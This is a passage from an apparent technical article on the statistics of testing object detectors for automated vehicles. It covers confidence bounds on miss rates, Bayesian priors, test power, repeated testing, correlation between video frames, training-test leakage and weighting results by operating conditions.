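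Hoeffding's inequality is still useful when the outcome is not a simple hit or miss. It applies to averages of any values between 0 and 1, such as the share of pedestrians missed in each image, for which the exact bound isn't valid. Even for these averages, there are sharper versions of the inequality, and the test that Patel and Jung use combines two of them. For a sample with no errors, the test reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ, so it is as tight as the zero-miss bound.

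### The Bayesian version

A 95% upper bound on the miss rate comes from a method that, over many tests, gives a bound that is too low at most 5% of the time. A bound of 0.1% therefore doesn't mean that the true miss rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.1%. To attach a probability to one detector's miss rate, a developer also has to say how probable each miss rate was before the test. In Bayesian statistics, these initial probabilities are called the prior, and the probabilities updated with the test results are called the posterior.

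The usual prior for a rate is a Beta distribution, because the update is then simple addition. If the prior is Beta(a, b) and the detector misses k of n objects:

posterior = Beta(a + k, b + n − k)

The prior therefore works like imaginary test data, where a is the number of misses and b is the number of detections. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every miss rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Its 95% upper bound is almost identical to the exact one. Thulin's formulas show that the exact bound for n objects equals the uniform-prior bound for n − 1 objects with the same number of misses.

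The choice of prior can matter a good deal when misses are rare. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), is another common choice for someone who claims to know little, but it puts more weight than the uniform prior on rates near 0 and 1. With the Jeffreys prior, the 95% bound reaches 0.1% after about 1,920 objects without a miss, over a third fewer than with the uniform prior. After 100 misses in 10,000 objects, the bounds from the two priors differ by less than 0.01 percentage points.

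A developer may have prior information, such as test results for an earlier version of the detector. Using it can reduce the amount of test data needed, but it can also determine the result. With a prior of Beta(1, 2995), the probability that the miss rate is below 0.1% is already 95% before the new version is tested. A reviewer would have to ask what justifies the roughly 3,000 detections the prior assumes, and whether the new version misses the same objects as the old one. The uniform prior gives only a 0.1% chance that the miss rate is below 0.1%. That is very pessimistic for a detector that has already done well in development, but a pessimistic prior is easier to defend in a safety claim than an optimistic one.

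Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, applied the uniform prior to a network that recognises traffic signs. The network found 470 of 480 construction-site signs, a measured recall of 98%. Detecting one of these signs would prompt an automated highway driving system to hand control back to the driver. They give a 95% interval of 95.6% to 99.1% and advise safety engineers to assume 95.6%. The interval seems to be mislabelled, because the counts give a 95% interval of 96.2% to 98.9%, and the published limits match a 99% interval. The advice to use the lower end is sound either way. At that end, the network might miss about 4% of the signs, nearly twice the measured 2.1%.

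The two approaches usually give similar numbers, so the choice depends mainly on which kind of claim the safety case requires. A probability statement about this detector's miss rate is easier to combine with other probabilities in a risk calculation. It is also what most readers think a confidence level means. The exact bound needs no prior, so the developer and regulator don't have to agree on one.

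### The chance that a good detector passes

The bounds so far limit the chance of accepting a bad detector, but the zero-miss test also often fails good ones. Suppose a detector's true miss rate is 0.05%, half of a 0.1% limit. Its chance of detecting all 2,995 objects in the test is 0.9995²⁹⁹⁵, or 22%, so it would fail nearly four times out of five. To have an 80% chance of passing, it would need a true miss rate of about 0.0075%, roughly one-thirteenth of the limit.

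A test's power is the chance that it confirms a true claim. Developers can raise it by testing more objects and allowing some misses. Each plan in the following table gives a detector whose true miss rate is at the 0.1% limit a 5% chance of passing.

| Test plan | True rate 0.05% | True rate 0.02% | True rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No misses in 2,995 | 22% | 55% | 74% |
| Up to 3 misses in 7,752 | 46% | 93% | 99% |
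| Up to 12 misses in 19,439 | 82% | over 99% | over 99% |

The last plan, from *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020), is for a car that has to brake for stationary objects on a straight road. They count a failure when the perception system doesn't place the object within braking distance. They calculate that if the true failure rate is 0.05%, an 80% chance of showing that it is below 0.1% takes 19,439 samples at 95% confidence and 31,839 at 99%. The first figure is six and a half times the zero-miss minimum. They call samples of this size practically manageable, which seems fair for single images of common objects but less so for rare ones, such as people lying in the road at night.

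A developer can estimate the number without special software from a formula in Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, a report on testing obstacle detection for trains:

n ≥ (z₁√(p(1 − p)) + z₂√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)²

Here p is the expected true failure rate and p₀ is the limit. z₁ is 0.84 for a 20% risk of failing the good detector, and z₂ is 1.645 for a 5% risk of passing one at the limit. With p = 0.05% and p₀ = 0.1%, the formula gives about 20,050 samples, close to the exact 19,439. Wiesbrock uses α for the risk of rejecting a good detector, but many engineers would expect α to be the risk of accepting a bad one. Someone who swapped the two risks by entering 5% for α and 20% for β would get about 16,060 samples and a test that passes a detector at the limit one time in five.

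The closer the true rate is to the limit, the more data the test needs, because the difference p₀ − p is squared in the denominator. If the true rate is 0.08% instead of 0.05%, the formula gives about 144,000 samples. *CORE-RL* (2026) finds the same steep growth in tests of software that controls simulated robots. A developer whose pilot test suggests a miss rate only slightly below the limit probably can't collect enough samples to prove that it is below, so improving the detector may take less work than testing it more.

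### Testing until the result passes

Because a good detector is so likely to fail this test, developers have a strong reason to try again. Suppose a developer tests 2,995 objects, finds a miss, sets the result aside and repeats the test with 2,995 new objects. A detector whose true miss rate is at the 0.1% limit has a 5% chance of passing each test, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. If the developer reports only the last test in the safety case, the claim of 95% confidence is false, even though the detector is unchanged and no image was reused.

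Keeping all of the data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose that after each miss the developer adds just enough objects for the exact bound to fall below 0.1% if there are no more misses, and so checks the result at 2,995, 4,742, 6,294 and 7,752 objects. A detector whose true miss rate is exactly 0.1% then passes at one of these four checks about 11% of the time, more than twice the stated 5%, because each check is another chance to pass by luck and the developer stops at the first pass. If the checks continued indefinitely, this detector would eventually pass. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which uses the zero-miss bound to check for false alarms, therefore requires the sample size to be fixed before anyone sees the outcomes.

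Stopping early because the detector is doing badly is harmless if the developer then gives up on the claim. The developer can also avoid the problem by planning for repeated checks, most simply by fixing their number and dividing the 5% between them. With four checks, each gets 1.25%, and the first requires 4,380 objects without a miss instead of 2,995.

Developers who want to check at any time can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true rate. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple construction, which allows an error probability of 6δ/(π²n²) at sample n. These probabilities add up to δ over an endless test. Being able to check at any time requires a larger sample, however. If a developer applied this schedule to the zero-miss bound and checked after every object, limiting the miss rate to 0.1% would require about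 23,600 detections in a row.

More refined confidence sequences loosen the bound less. In an evaluation of AI agents, *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports an upper bound of 6.6% on one error rate with a fixed sample size and 19.2% with a confidence sequence, from the same data. A bound nearly three times as high is a large penalty if the developer needs only one or two extra checks, but it may be worthwhile for a test fleet that adds recordings every week.

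## Why thousands of frames may be only a few samples

A car that films one pedestrian for five seconds at ten frames per second records 50 frames. If the detector finds the pedestrian in the first frame, it will very likely find them in the second, which shows the same coat against the same wall from almost the same angle. The bounds on the miss rate assume independent samples, so a developer who counts these frames as 50 separate pedestrians greatly overstates the evidence.

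### Why frames succeed and fail together

Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, argue that detection depends mainly on features of the object and its surroundings that last from one frame to the next. In their example from KITTI, a detector detects a car for some time, misses it for three frames in a row, and then detects it again. They attribute the misses to the car's distance and to its black surfaces, which absorb laser light. Neither changes much within a few frames.

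If each miss had an independent 5% chance, three in a row would happen once in 8,000 times. Motro and Ghosh show how assuming independence distorts the estimates of a tracker, the software that links detections over time. If the tracker started with a 99.9% probability that the car was present, three misses would lower it to 11%. If the tracker allowed for misses that persist, the probability would still be 87.5%. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, raise the same concern about robots that look for unsafe areas, because an area that is hard to detect at one moment is likely to be hard to detect at the next. They therefore assume a lower detection probability.

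Objects in the same frame also share causes of failure. Low sun or a dirty lens can hide everyone in the image at once, and people walking in a group hide each other. A recorded sequence usually covers one stretch of road in one kind of weather, and sequences from the same day may share both.

### Intracluster correlation and the design effect

Statisticians call a group of related outcomes a cluster. Here a cluster is all the frames of one pedestrian. The intracluster correlation, ρ, is the correlation between two outcomes from the same cluster. It is 0 if the result in one frame gives no information about the result in another, and 1 if the detector finds each pedestrian either in every frame or in none. For a true miss rate p:

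chance of a miss in one frame, given a miss in another frame of the same pedestrian = p + ρ(1 − p)

With p = 0.1% and ρ = 0.5, this chance is about 50%, or 500 times the average.

The design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of the measured miss rate. If each cluster has m frames:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = number of frames / design effect

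The term m − 1 appears because each frame is correlated with the m − 1 other frames of the same pedestrian. Suppose a test contains 200 pedestrians, each seen in 50 frames, and the detector misses nobody in any of the 10,000 frames. With ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so the frames count as about 392 independent frames. The table shows the zero-miss bound calculated from the effective sample size.

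| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.02 | 1.98 | 5,051 | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 1,695 | 0.18% |
| 0.5 | 25.5 | 392 | 0.76% |
| 1 | 50 | 200 | 1.5% |

Even a correlation of 0.02 doubles the bound. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that correlations usually range from 0 to 0.2 in studies that sample whole groups, such as seminar groups of students. Consecutive frames of one pedestrian are much more alike than two students in a seminar, so a correlation of 0.5 is not an extreme assumption.

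Filming the same people for longer hardly helps. With ρ = 0.5, no pedestrian can count as more than 1/ρ = 2 independent samples. If the car filmed each of the 200 pedestrians in 500 frames instead of 50, the effective sample size would rise only from 392 to 399. Labelling 5 well-spaced frames of each pedestrian would still give 333, with a tenth as many frames to label as 50 each. A developer with the capacity to label 10,000 frames could raise the effective sample size to 3,333 by labelling 5 frames each of 2,000 pedestrians.

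The formula assumes clusters of equal size, but a car waiting at a crossing may film one person for a minute and another for a second. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* recommends using the average cluster size when sizes vary little, and treats the largest size as the cautious choice. Suppose half of the 200 pedestrians appear in 10 frames each and half in 90 each. The exact variance calculation gives an effective sample size of 241. Using the average cluster size, which is still 50, gives 392, while using the largest gives 220, which is much closer.

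### Why a test without misses can't reveal ρ

A developer estimates ρ by comparing how much results vary between pedestrians with how much they vary between frames of the same pedestrian. If the detector misses nobody, there is no variation of either kind, so the test can't distinguish ρ = 0 from ρ = 1, although the upper bounds for those two values differ by a factor of 50.

Health statisticians face the same problem when nobody in a survey sample has a condition. Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, note that the estimated variance is then zero and the effective sample size is undefined. In that case, they use the plain sample size and refer the figure to an official for statistical review. Using the plain sample size in a detector test would mean treating all 10,000 frames as independent, which gives a bound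 of 0.03%, the most optimistic value in the table.

The upper bound on the miss rate depends on more than ρ. The design effect describes the variance of the measured rate, but the chance of a test with no misses also depends on how the misses are spread over pedestrians. Suppose the detector misses a few hard-to-detect pedestrians in about half of their frames and never misses anyone else. Then ρ is about 0.5 and the upper bound is 0.74%, close to the 0.76% in the table. If the pedestrians' individual miss rates instead follow a Beta distribution with the same ρ, the bound is 0.33%. The design effect gives nearly the most cautious bound for a given ρ, but the developer still has to justify the value of ρ.

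One option is to raise the score threshold until misses appear and estimate ρ from those. However, any misses at the normal threshold probably come from a few very difficult pedestrians, so they may be more strongly clustered than the misses added by raising the threshold.

Salako and Zhao (2022) show in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that correlation between tests can undermine even a perfect record. They calculate the lowest confidence in the software that is consistent with an assessor's stated beliefs and the test results. In one example, the assessor is 75% sure before testing that the software fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. If the tests are independent, each success raises the assessor's confidence. But if the assessor allows some chance that the tests are positively correlated, confidence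 first rises and eventually falls as successes accumulate. A very long run of successes could come from a reliable system, but it could also come from an unreliable one whose tests all succeed together, perhaps because they are all easy.

In some of their cases, a record with a few isolated failures therefore gives more confidence than a clean one, because it shows that the outcomes are not completely dependent on one another. These are worst-case results, and an assessor who can justify stronger beliefs about the software may avoid them. For detector tests, they are a good reason to look for evidence of independence in how the recordings were made, because a longer clean record can't provide it.

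### Using pedestrians or sequences as the units

The simplest remedy is to give each cluster one value and count clusters. For each of the 200 pedestrians, the developer calculates the share of frames in which the detector missed them. If every share is zero, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 1.5%. This bound doesn't require an estimate of ρ, but it assumes that the pedestrians are independent of each other. If they came from 40 recordings and misses within a recording might be correlated, the developer should count recordings instead, which raises the bound to 7.2%.

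*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) also recommends this approach for clustered data. In its example, 600 rows in groups of 20 with ρ = 0.6 count as about 48 independent samples. Because ρ is rarely known precisely, it advises basing the sample size on the number of groups, which here is 30.

Once some sequences have miss rates above zero, the developer needs a bound for averages, such as Hoeffding's inequality. Averaging by sequence can also change the quantity being bounded. Suppose a detector misses 4 of 40 pedestrians in a short sequence and 4 of 400 in a long one. The average of the two miss rates is 5.5%, but the miss rate over all pedestrians is 1.8%. The developer should decide before the test which of these rates the safety claim is about.

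Resampling whole sequences, a form of the bootstrap, still uses the ordinary miss rate. If a test has 39 sequences, a program draws 39 of them at random, allowing repeats, and calculates recall on those. It does this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the values form the 95% confidence interval. *What Do Interaction Representations Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of violence detection in video, uses this method because treating correlated frames as independent is "a form of pseudo-replication".

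In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) tested a detector on HIT-UAV, a set of thermal drone images with 12,312 labels marking people. The frame numbers suggest that the images come from 39 blocks of recording. The detector found 54.5% of the people, and resampling the blocks gave a 95% interval of 49.9% to 58.9%. If the labels had been independent, the interval would have been about 53.6% to 55.4%. About 470 independent labels would normally give an interval as wide as the published one, which implies a design effect of 26. With an average of 316 labels per block, a ρ of only about 0.08 is enough to produce a design effect that large.

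*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the clustered standard error, a formula for the same purpose that adds a term for each pair of results in the same cluster. Neither method works on a test without misses. Every resample also has no misses, so the interval has zero width, and the clustered standard error is zero. Counting clusters is safer for such a test.

### Near-duplicates in the training data

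Dependence between test images makes measured recall less certain but does not bias it upward or downward. If near-duplicates of the test images are also in the training data, measured recall is likely to be too high, because the detector has in effect trained on the test images. This is called leakage, and confidence bounds do not correct for it.

A test set can have dependent frames, leakage from the training data, or both. A thousand frames from one drive through a new city have no leakage but are highly dependent. If a developer tests the detector on one frame from each of a thousand unrelated drives and trains it on the rest, the test frames may be independent of each other, but each has a near-duplicate in the training data.

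The usual cause is a random split of individual frames. For *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), Babu, Pandey and colleagues interviewed ten engineers at a car manufacturer. All six who worked directly on data and models had encountered leakage. One had pooled images from several vehicles and randomly assigned 70% to training and 30% to validation. Those who had encountered the problem in industry said they caught it early, well before production. Published datasets have it too. *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (2026) warns that a random split of VisDrone, a set of drone videos, can put neighbouring frames in both training and validation data.

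The effect on recall can be large. In HIT-UAV, all 39 blocks supply frames to both the training and the test data. Venkat and Anjali trained a small detector and set its threshold for 0.1 false alarms per frame on validation data. It found 32.7% of people with the published split, but 12.3% when they kept whole blocks out of training. They call the comparison exploratory because they had tuned part of the detector on frames from some of the held-out blocks. They also caution that it does not separate leakage from other differences between the two tests. *A geometric and deep learning reproducible pipeline for monitoring floating anthropogenic debris* (2025) reports a similar drop for a detector of rubbish in rivers. With the leakage removed, the true-positive rate fell from 0.97 to 0.63 for one class of debris and from 0.82 to 0.29 for another, though a third stayed at 1.00.

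Leakage sometimes matters less than this. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reports that about 3% of the validation images in COCO, a widely used set of everyday photographs, are near-duplicates of training images. Even if a detector found every object in those images, its measured miss rate would fall by only about 3% of its value, for example from 1% to 0.97%.

The remedy is to keep whole sequences together when splitting the data, but this may not be enough if a car drives the same road twice. One engineer interviewed by Babu and colleagues had found images of the same place, taken while driving in different directions, on both sides of a split. According to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), some of the same places appear in both the training and test data of nuScenes and of Argoverse 2, another driving dataset. When researchers separated the data by location, scores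 for software that draws road maps from sensor data fell significantly.

Splitting each scene by time, with earlier frames for training and later ones for testing, is also a weak safeguard against inflated scores. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) compares three kinds of split for software that separates the colours of surfaces from the lighting. The average score was 17.65 decibels with a random split, 17.28 with a split by time and 16.16 with entirely new scenes. Splitting by time therefore removed only about a quarter of the random split's inflation, because the training and test frames still showed the same materials and lighting.

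How strict a split should be depends on the safety claim. A shuttle that will always drive one route can reasonably be tested on that route, using recordings from days that are not in the training data. A car sold for use across a country needs to be tested in places that are not in the training data. The engineers in Babu and colleagues' study suggested checking splits with GPS positions and with software that searches for similar images. Several also treated results that looked too good as a warning sign.

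### What KITTI and nuScenes can support

Patel and Jung measured how much the choice of unit changes the conclusions of a test. For each of two datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, they trained four PointPillars networks, a common design for finding cars in laser scans, and combined the networks' boxes. They chose a threshold for filtering out doubtful boxes under one condition, then tested under another whether it kept the average share of wrong boxes per frame below a limit. They did this in both directions between near and far cars, between clear weather and rain, and between the two datasets.

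They set limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% in advance as performance targets. They also tried 5% and 10% to see how loose a limit had to be before the data could show whether a filter met it. They could not select a threshold at 0.1% or 0.01%. Testing the other three limits (1%, 5% and 10%) with two kinds of filter and five random divisions of the data gave 240 outcomes. A test was decisive if its 95% interval lay entirely on one side of the limit, showing either that the filter met the limit or that it didn't.

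Counting frames as independent units made 168 of the 240 outcomes decisive. Giving each recorded sequence one value and counting sequences instead left only 5 decisive. All five showed that a filter met the 10% limit on nuScenes, and none showed that a filter exceeded any limit.

They also ran a version that divided the data by sequence but still counted frames. Filters that had clearly exceeded a limit in the first analysis, on at least four of the five divisions, did so again. Near-duplicates shared between the data for choosing a threshold and the data for testing it therefore don't explain those results. The loss of decisive outcomes comes mainly from counting sequences, which leaves far fewer units:

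| | nuScenes | KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| Validation frames | 6,019 | 3,769 |
| Recorded sequences | 150 | 45 |
| Sequences for choosing a threshold | 68 | 20 |
| Needed at a 1% limit | 299 | 299 |
| Sequences for testing it | 67 | 21 |
| Needed at a 1% limit | 368 | 368 |

The test needs 368 sequences rather than 299 because it checks both sides of the limit and allows a 2.5% chance of error on each. Even with no wrong boxes, 67 nuScenes sequences could show only that the rate is below 5.4%, and 21 KITTI sequences only that it is below 16.1%. The rain data are weaker still because the 968 frames recorded in rain come from 24 sequences, of which at most 12 are available for the test.

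The study sets a limit on wrong boxes, not missed objects, so the drop from 168 decisive outcomes to 5 does not show how many tests of recall would be decisive. The required numbers of sequences also apply to recall, because the zero-miss formula requires only independent units whose error share is between 0 and 1. Under the same test, a claim that a detector misses at most 1% of cars would therefore need at least 368 independent sequences. Patel and Jung say that a safety argument using their filter also needs such a limit on missed objects.

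Patel and Jung treat each sequence as one unit until a developer has shown that frames are independent, and they acknowledge that this discards the variation within each sequence. The number of sequences may be lower than the true number of independent units, because a nuScenes sequence lasts about 20 seconds and can show dozens of cars, and the detector might miss one for reasons that don't affect the others. It could also be higher, because some nuScenes sequences are pieces of one longer drive, with the same vehicle, day and weather. Patel and Jung leave estimating the dependence between frames to future work.

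They call for at least 299 sequences to choose a threshold and another 368 to test it, in every condition that the safety argument covers. At 20 seconds each, the 667 sequences take less than four hours of driving per condition. Making them independent is harder, since four hours of continuous filming in one rainstorm would be much closer to a single sample than to 667.

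## Average recall and recall in each condition

Suppose a detector finds 99% of pedestrians by day and 90% at night. If 5% of the pedestrians in the test set appear in night images, overall recall is 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 90% = 98.55%. A taxi service using the same detector, but meeting 40% of its pedestrians at night, would get 0.6 × 99% + 0.4 × 90% = 95.4%. Its miss rate would be 4.6%, about three times the 1.45% measured on the test set.

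The wrong mix can also lead a developer to choose the worse detector. A second detector that finds 98% of pedestrians by day and 97% at night would have a recall of 97.95% on this test set, lower than the first detector's. In the taxi service, it would find 97.6% of pedestrians and miss about half as many as the first.

### What the operational mix has to count

The operational mix is how often each condition occurs in actual use. It supplies the weights in the sum:

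recall in operation = Σ wᵢ × recallᵢ

Here wᵢ is the share of all pedestrians the vehicle will meet who appear in condition i, and the shares add up to 1.

Each condition's weight has to be its share of pedestrians, because recall is the fraction of pedestrians detected. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (Becker, Weiss and Hübner, 2026) lists the contents of BDD100K, a large set of driving images. Night images make up 46% of its validation images of city streets by day or night, but contain only 24% of the people. For the first detector above, weighting night at 46% gives an average recall of 94.9%, while weighting it at 24% gives 96.8%. Weights based on driving hours would probably also count night too heavily, since fewer people are out then. If the safety claim is about misses per hour, the developer also needs to know how many pedestrians the vehicle meets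 per hour in each condition.

A test set's mix of conditions is rarely a good substitute for the mix a vehicle meets in use. *BDD100K* (2018) reports that its dataset has about as many night videos as day videos and large portions of rain and snow. That variety is useful for research, but it doesn't describe the conditions any particular vehicle drives in. A vehicle's mix can also change after release, for example when a taxi service extends its hours. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) proposes counting how often each condition occurs across all running vehicles and updating the weights from the pooled counts.

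If the developer knows only that the night share will be between 30% and 50%, the claim should use 50%, which gives a recall of 94.5%.

A mismatch also loosens the statistical bound, even when the detector misses nobody. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, give a slightly cautious formula for a test without failures:

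upper bound = largest value of (wᵢ / nᵢ) × ln(1/δ)

Here nᵢ is the number of test objects in condition i, and δ is again 5%. The formula assumes the worst case consistent with a clean test, in which all failures lie in the condition with the fewest test objects relative to its share of operation. With 3,000 pedestrians and a mix of conditions that matches operation, the bound is the usual 0.1%. If only 150 of them appear at night but night makes up 40% of operation, the bound is 0.4/150 × 3.0 = 0.8%, eight times as high.

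Bishop and Povyakalo were considering nuclear protection systems, which must shut down a reactor in several kinds of emergency. In their worked example, only 6 of 3,000 tests cover a rare kind. If that kind makes up 10.2% of emergencies instead of 0.2%, the bound rises from 0.1% to 4%. Adding 300 tests of that kind would have limited the rise to 0.22%.

### Recall by weather and time of day

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the ODD into situations, such as rain at night, and estimate recall in each. They trained a YOLOv12 detector on BDD100K and counted the people it found and missed in the validation images. The intervals below are exact 95% intervals that treat each person as an independent trial, as Herd and colleagues do.

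| Situation | Found | Missed | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 65% to 66% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 64% to 66% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 53% to 63% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 22.7% | 8% to 45% |

Recall drops sharply in fog, which the overall figure does not show. Overall recall is also slightly higher than recall on clear days, so the detector must do better in some other condition than it does on clear days, which Herd and colleagues treat as benign.

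For each situation, they start from the uniform prior and update it with the counts, which gives a recall estimate of 25% for fog at dawn or dusk. They express the results in subjective logic, a calculus that represents belief and uncertainty separately, and combine them, weighting each situation by how often it occurs. The combined recall is again 65.3%, because the weights come from the same dataset. But its uncertainty is 21 times as large, equivalent to a sample of about 1,150 people instead of 24,650. A developer who knows how often each situation occurs in real operation could replace the weights, which a single pooled count doesn't allow.

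Herd and colleagues suggest using the recall estimate for each condition to decide what to do next. They would improve the detector where recall is low with little uncertainty, and run more tests where recall is adequate but highly uncertain. They put fog at dawn or dusk in the second group, but an estimate of 25% is hardly adequate. The detector probably needs both improvement and more tests, or the vehicle should stay out of fog.

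The evidence on fog is weaker than the interval suggests. Becker and colleagues list 13 foggy images in the BDD100K validation split, only one of them at dawn or dusk, so all 22 people seem to come from a single photograph, with the same fog, light and camera. A sample of one image provides almost no evidence about fog in general. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) left BDD100K's foggy images out of its tests because 13 images "cannot be seen as representative in any way".

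The other rows also count people in the same image as independent trials. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that failures may cluster within a situation, for instance among people in dark clothing at night. The pooled total of 24,650 is also hard to explain, because *The Impact of Different Backbone Architecture on Autonomous Vehicle Dataset* (2023) counts only 13,262 pedestrians and 649 riders in the validation images. If the total counts some people twice, that also makes its interval too narrow.

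With very little data, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. The test included only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. The method gives an estimated recall of 33%, but the exact interval for 0 detections out of 1 runs from 0% to 97.5%. The 33% is useful only as a sign that the situation needs more tests, which is how Herd and colleagues present it.

Errors in the weather labels distort measured recall most in rare conditions. Suppose 1% of the people in the clear daytime images were wrongly labelled as being in fog at dawn or dusk. That would add about 42 people to the fog group, of whom the detector found about 28, and measured recall in fog would rise from 23% to 51%. Such errors are likely when software assigns the labels. In the *BDD100K* paper, a network that classified images by weather and scene was right only about 50% to 60% of the time.

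### The cost of separate claims

If the mix of conditions in the test matches the mix in operation, a test with no misses among 299 independent pedestrians supports a 1% upper limit on the average miss rate. Supporting the same limit separately for each of 20 conditions takes 299 pedestrians per condition, again with no misses, or 5,980 in total. Whether that is enough depends on how the developer uses the results.

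As with repeated tests, luck has more chances: if all 20 conditions were at the limit, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. To have 95% confidence that all 20 claims hold together, the developer can again divide the 5% between them, which leaves 0.25% for each:

n ≥ ln(0.0025) / ln(0.99) = 596.1

Each condition then needs 597 pedestrians without a miss, and the whole test needs 11,940.

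A sample of 299 per condition is enough only if the developer commits in advance to rejecting the detector if any condition fails. A detector with a bad condition then has at most a 5% chance of approval, however many other conditions there are, because the bad condition has to pass its own test. But good detectors would almost never be approved. One with a true miss rate of 0.1% in every condition, a tenth of the limit, would pass any one test 74% of the time but all 20 only 0.25% of the time. The developer would then be tempted to keep the 15 or so conditions that passed and remove the rest from the ODD. If that is allowed, the chance of approving at least one bad condition can again reach 64%, so each condition needs a sample of 597.

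The number of conditions affects the total sample size more than dividing the 5% among them does. BDD100K labels six kinds of weather, six kinds of scene and three times of day, which makes 108 combinations. A joint claim about all of them would need 764 pedestrians for each combination, which is not much more than 597, but 82,512 in total. Herd and colleagues expect a realistic ODD to have dozens of such dimensions, which would leave many situations with almost no data.

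Setting a strict limit on the average miss rate and a looser one in each condition requires less data. Claiming jointly that the miss rate is below 5% in each of 20 conditions takes 117 pedestrians per condition, or 2,340 in total. The looser limit would catch a collapse in recall like the one in fog, but not a rise in the miss rate from 1% to 3%.

### Sampling rare conditions on purpose

If 1% of pedestrians appear in fog, a random sample of 2,000 contains about 20 of them. The developer could instead label 1,000 in fog and 1,000 in other weather. Suppose the detector misses 300 of the first group and 20 of the second. The plain miss rate is 320/2,000 = 16%, which describes no real operation. Reweighting gives the right estimate:

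miss rate in operation = 0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 2% = 2.28%

The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies from sample to sample. The standard error of the miss rate in fog falls from about 10 percentage points with 20 pedestrians to 1.4 with 1,000. The overall estimate becomes less precise, and its standard error rises from 0.33 to 0.44 points, because half of the labels are now from fog, which contributes little to the total.

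Targeted sampling can also improve the overall estimate if it favours conditions that are both common and difficult. The standard error is smallest when nᵢ is proportional to wᵢ√(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)), where pᵢ is the miss rate in condition i. In the taxi example, two thirds of the labelled pedestrians would come from night scenes. A sample of 1,000 pedestrians chosen this way gives as precise an estimate as about 1,300 sampled in operational proportions. The developer needs rough estimates of the miss rates beforehand, perhaps from a small pilot test.

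*Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) takes this further for image classifiers. It proposes a method that searches for inputs the network is likely to get wrong, adapts its selection as results come in, and still gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy. A simpler approach groups inputs by the network's own score, but *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) calls this fragile. Grouping by score would suit object detectors even less, because a missed pedestrian may have no box and therefore no score.

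Reweighting requires every object in the population to have had a known, nonzero chance of selection. A test that picks only the most dangerous-looking images doesn't meet this requirement. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, gave each of 1,000 driving images a risk score based on conditions such as darkness, small pedestrians and people near vehicles, and selected the 200 with the highest scores. Of these, 98.5% had a "critical failure", meaning at least one missed pedestrian in a risky condition, compared with 34.0% of images in a random selection.

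Most of that increase follows from the definition. Of the 1,000 images, 634 had a risk score of zero, so only about 37% of a random selection could count. The miss rate per pedestrian was lower in the risky selection, at 87.3% against 95.5%, probably because several risk labels came from the detector's own boxes, so an image in which it found nobody couldn't receive them. Hüger says the failure share is not an unbiased measure of performance. It is useful for finding examples to study, but it can't support a claim about recall.

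Selection also can't add conditions that are missing from the data. Only two of the 1,000 images were night scenes, and both were already in the risky selection. Even datasets collected for bad weather are small. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that Foggy Driving, a dataset of real foggy scenes, has 101 images. Even if the images were independent and a detector missed nobody in them, the 95% upper bound on the share of foggy images with a miss would be 2.9%.

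### Modelling the ODD as a probability distribution

The taxi example has only two weights. With thousands of combinations of weather, place and traffic, nobody can write down each probability by hand. In September 2026, Wiesbrock proposed a way to build a probability distribution for the whole ODD, using automatic train operation as the example.

The model starts from a structured list of what can occur, such as kinds of track, signals and weather, with each property divided into classes. A combination of classes is an abstract test case. The engineer specifies how often each class occurs on its own and describes dependencies in simple terms, for instance that some kinds of line tend to have tighter curves. An algorithm then calculates the probability of every combination from these frequencies and dependencies.

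A developer can draw abstract test cases at random from the model and turn them into simulated scenes, which then occur in the right proportions. Alternatively, the developer can reweight existing test results by sorting the test images into classes and weighting each image by its class's probability in the model divided by the class's share of the test set. Reweighting works only if every class that matters has test data, and Wiesbrock points out that the statistical significance has to be recalculated, because a few images from a thinly tested class may carry much of the weight.

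Writing the probabilities down has the advantage that others can dispute them. A regulator can ask why fog has a weight of 1%, and someone can check the figure against weather records. But the results depend on the model. In the railway example, Wiesbrock spreads the positions of signals and road crossings evenly along the line and ignores that drivers slow down near a crossing. These simplifications are for a demonstration. In a real test, they could give the dangerous combinations the wrong weight, and a confidence bound wouldn't reflect that error. The method has not yet been compared with conventional test methods.

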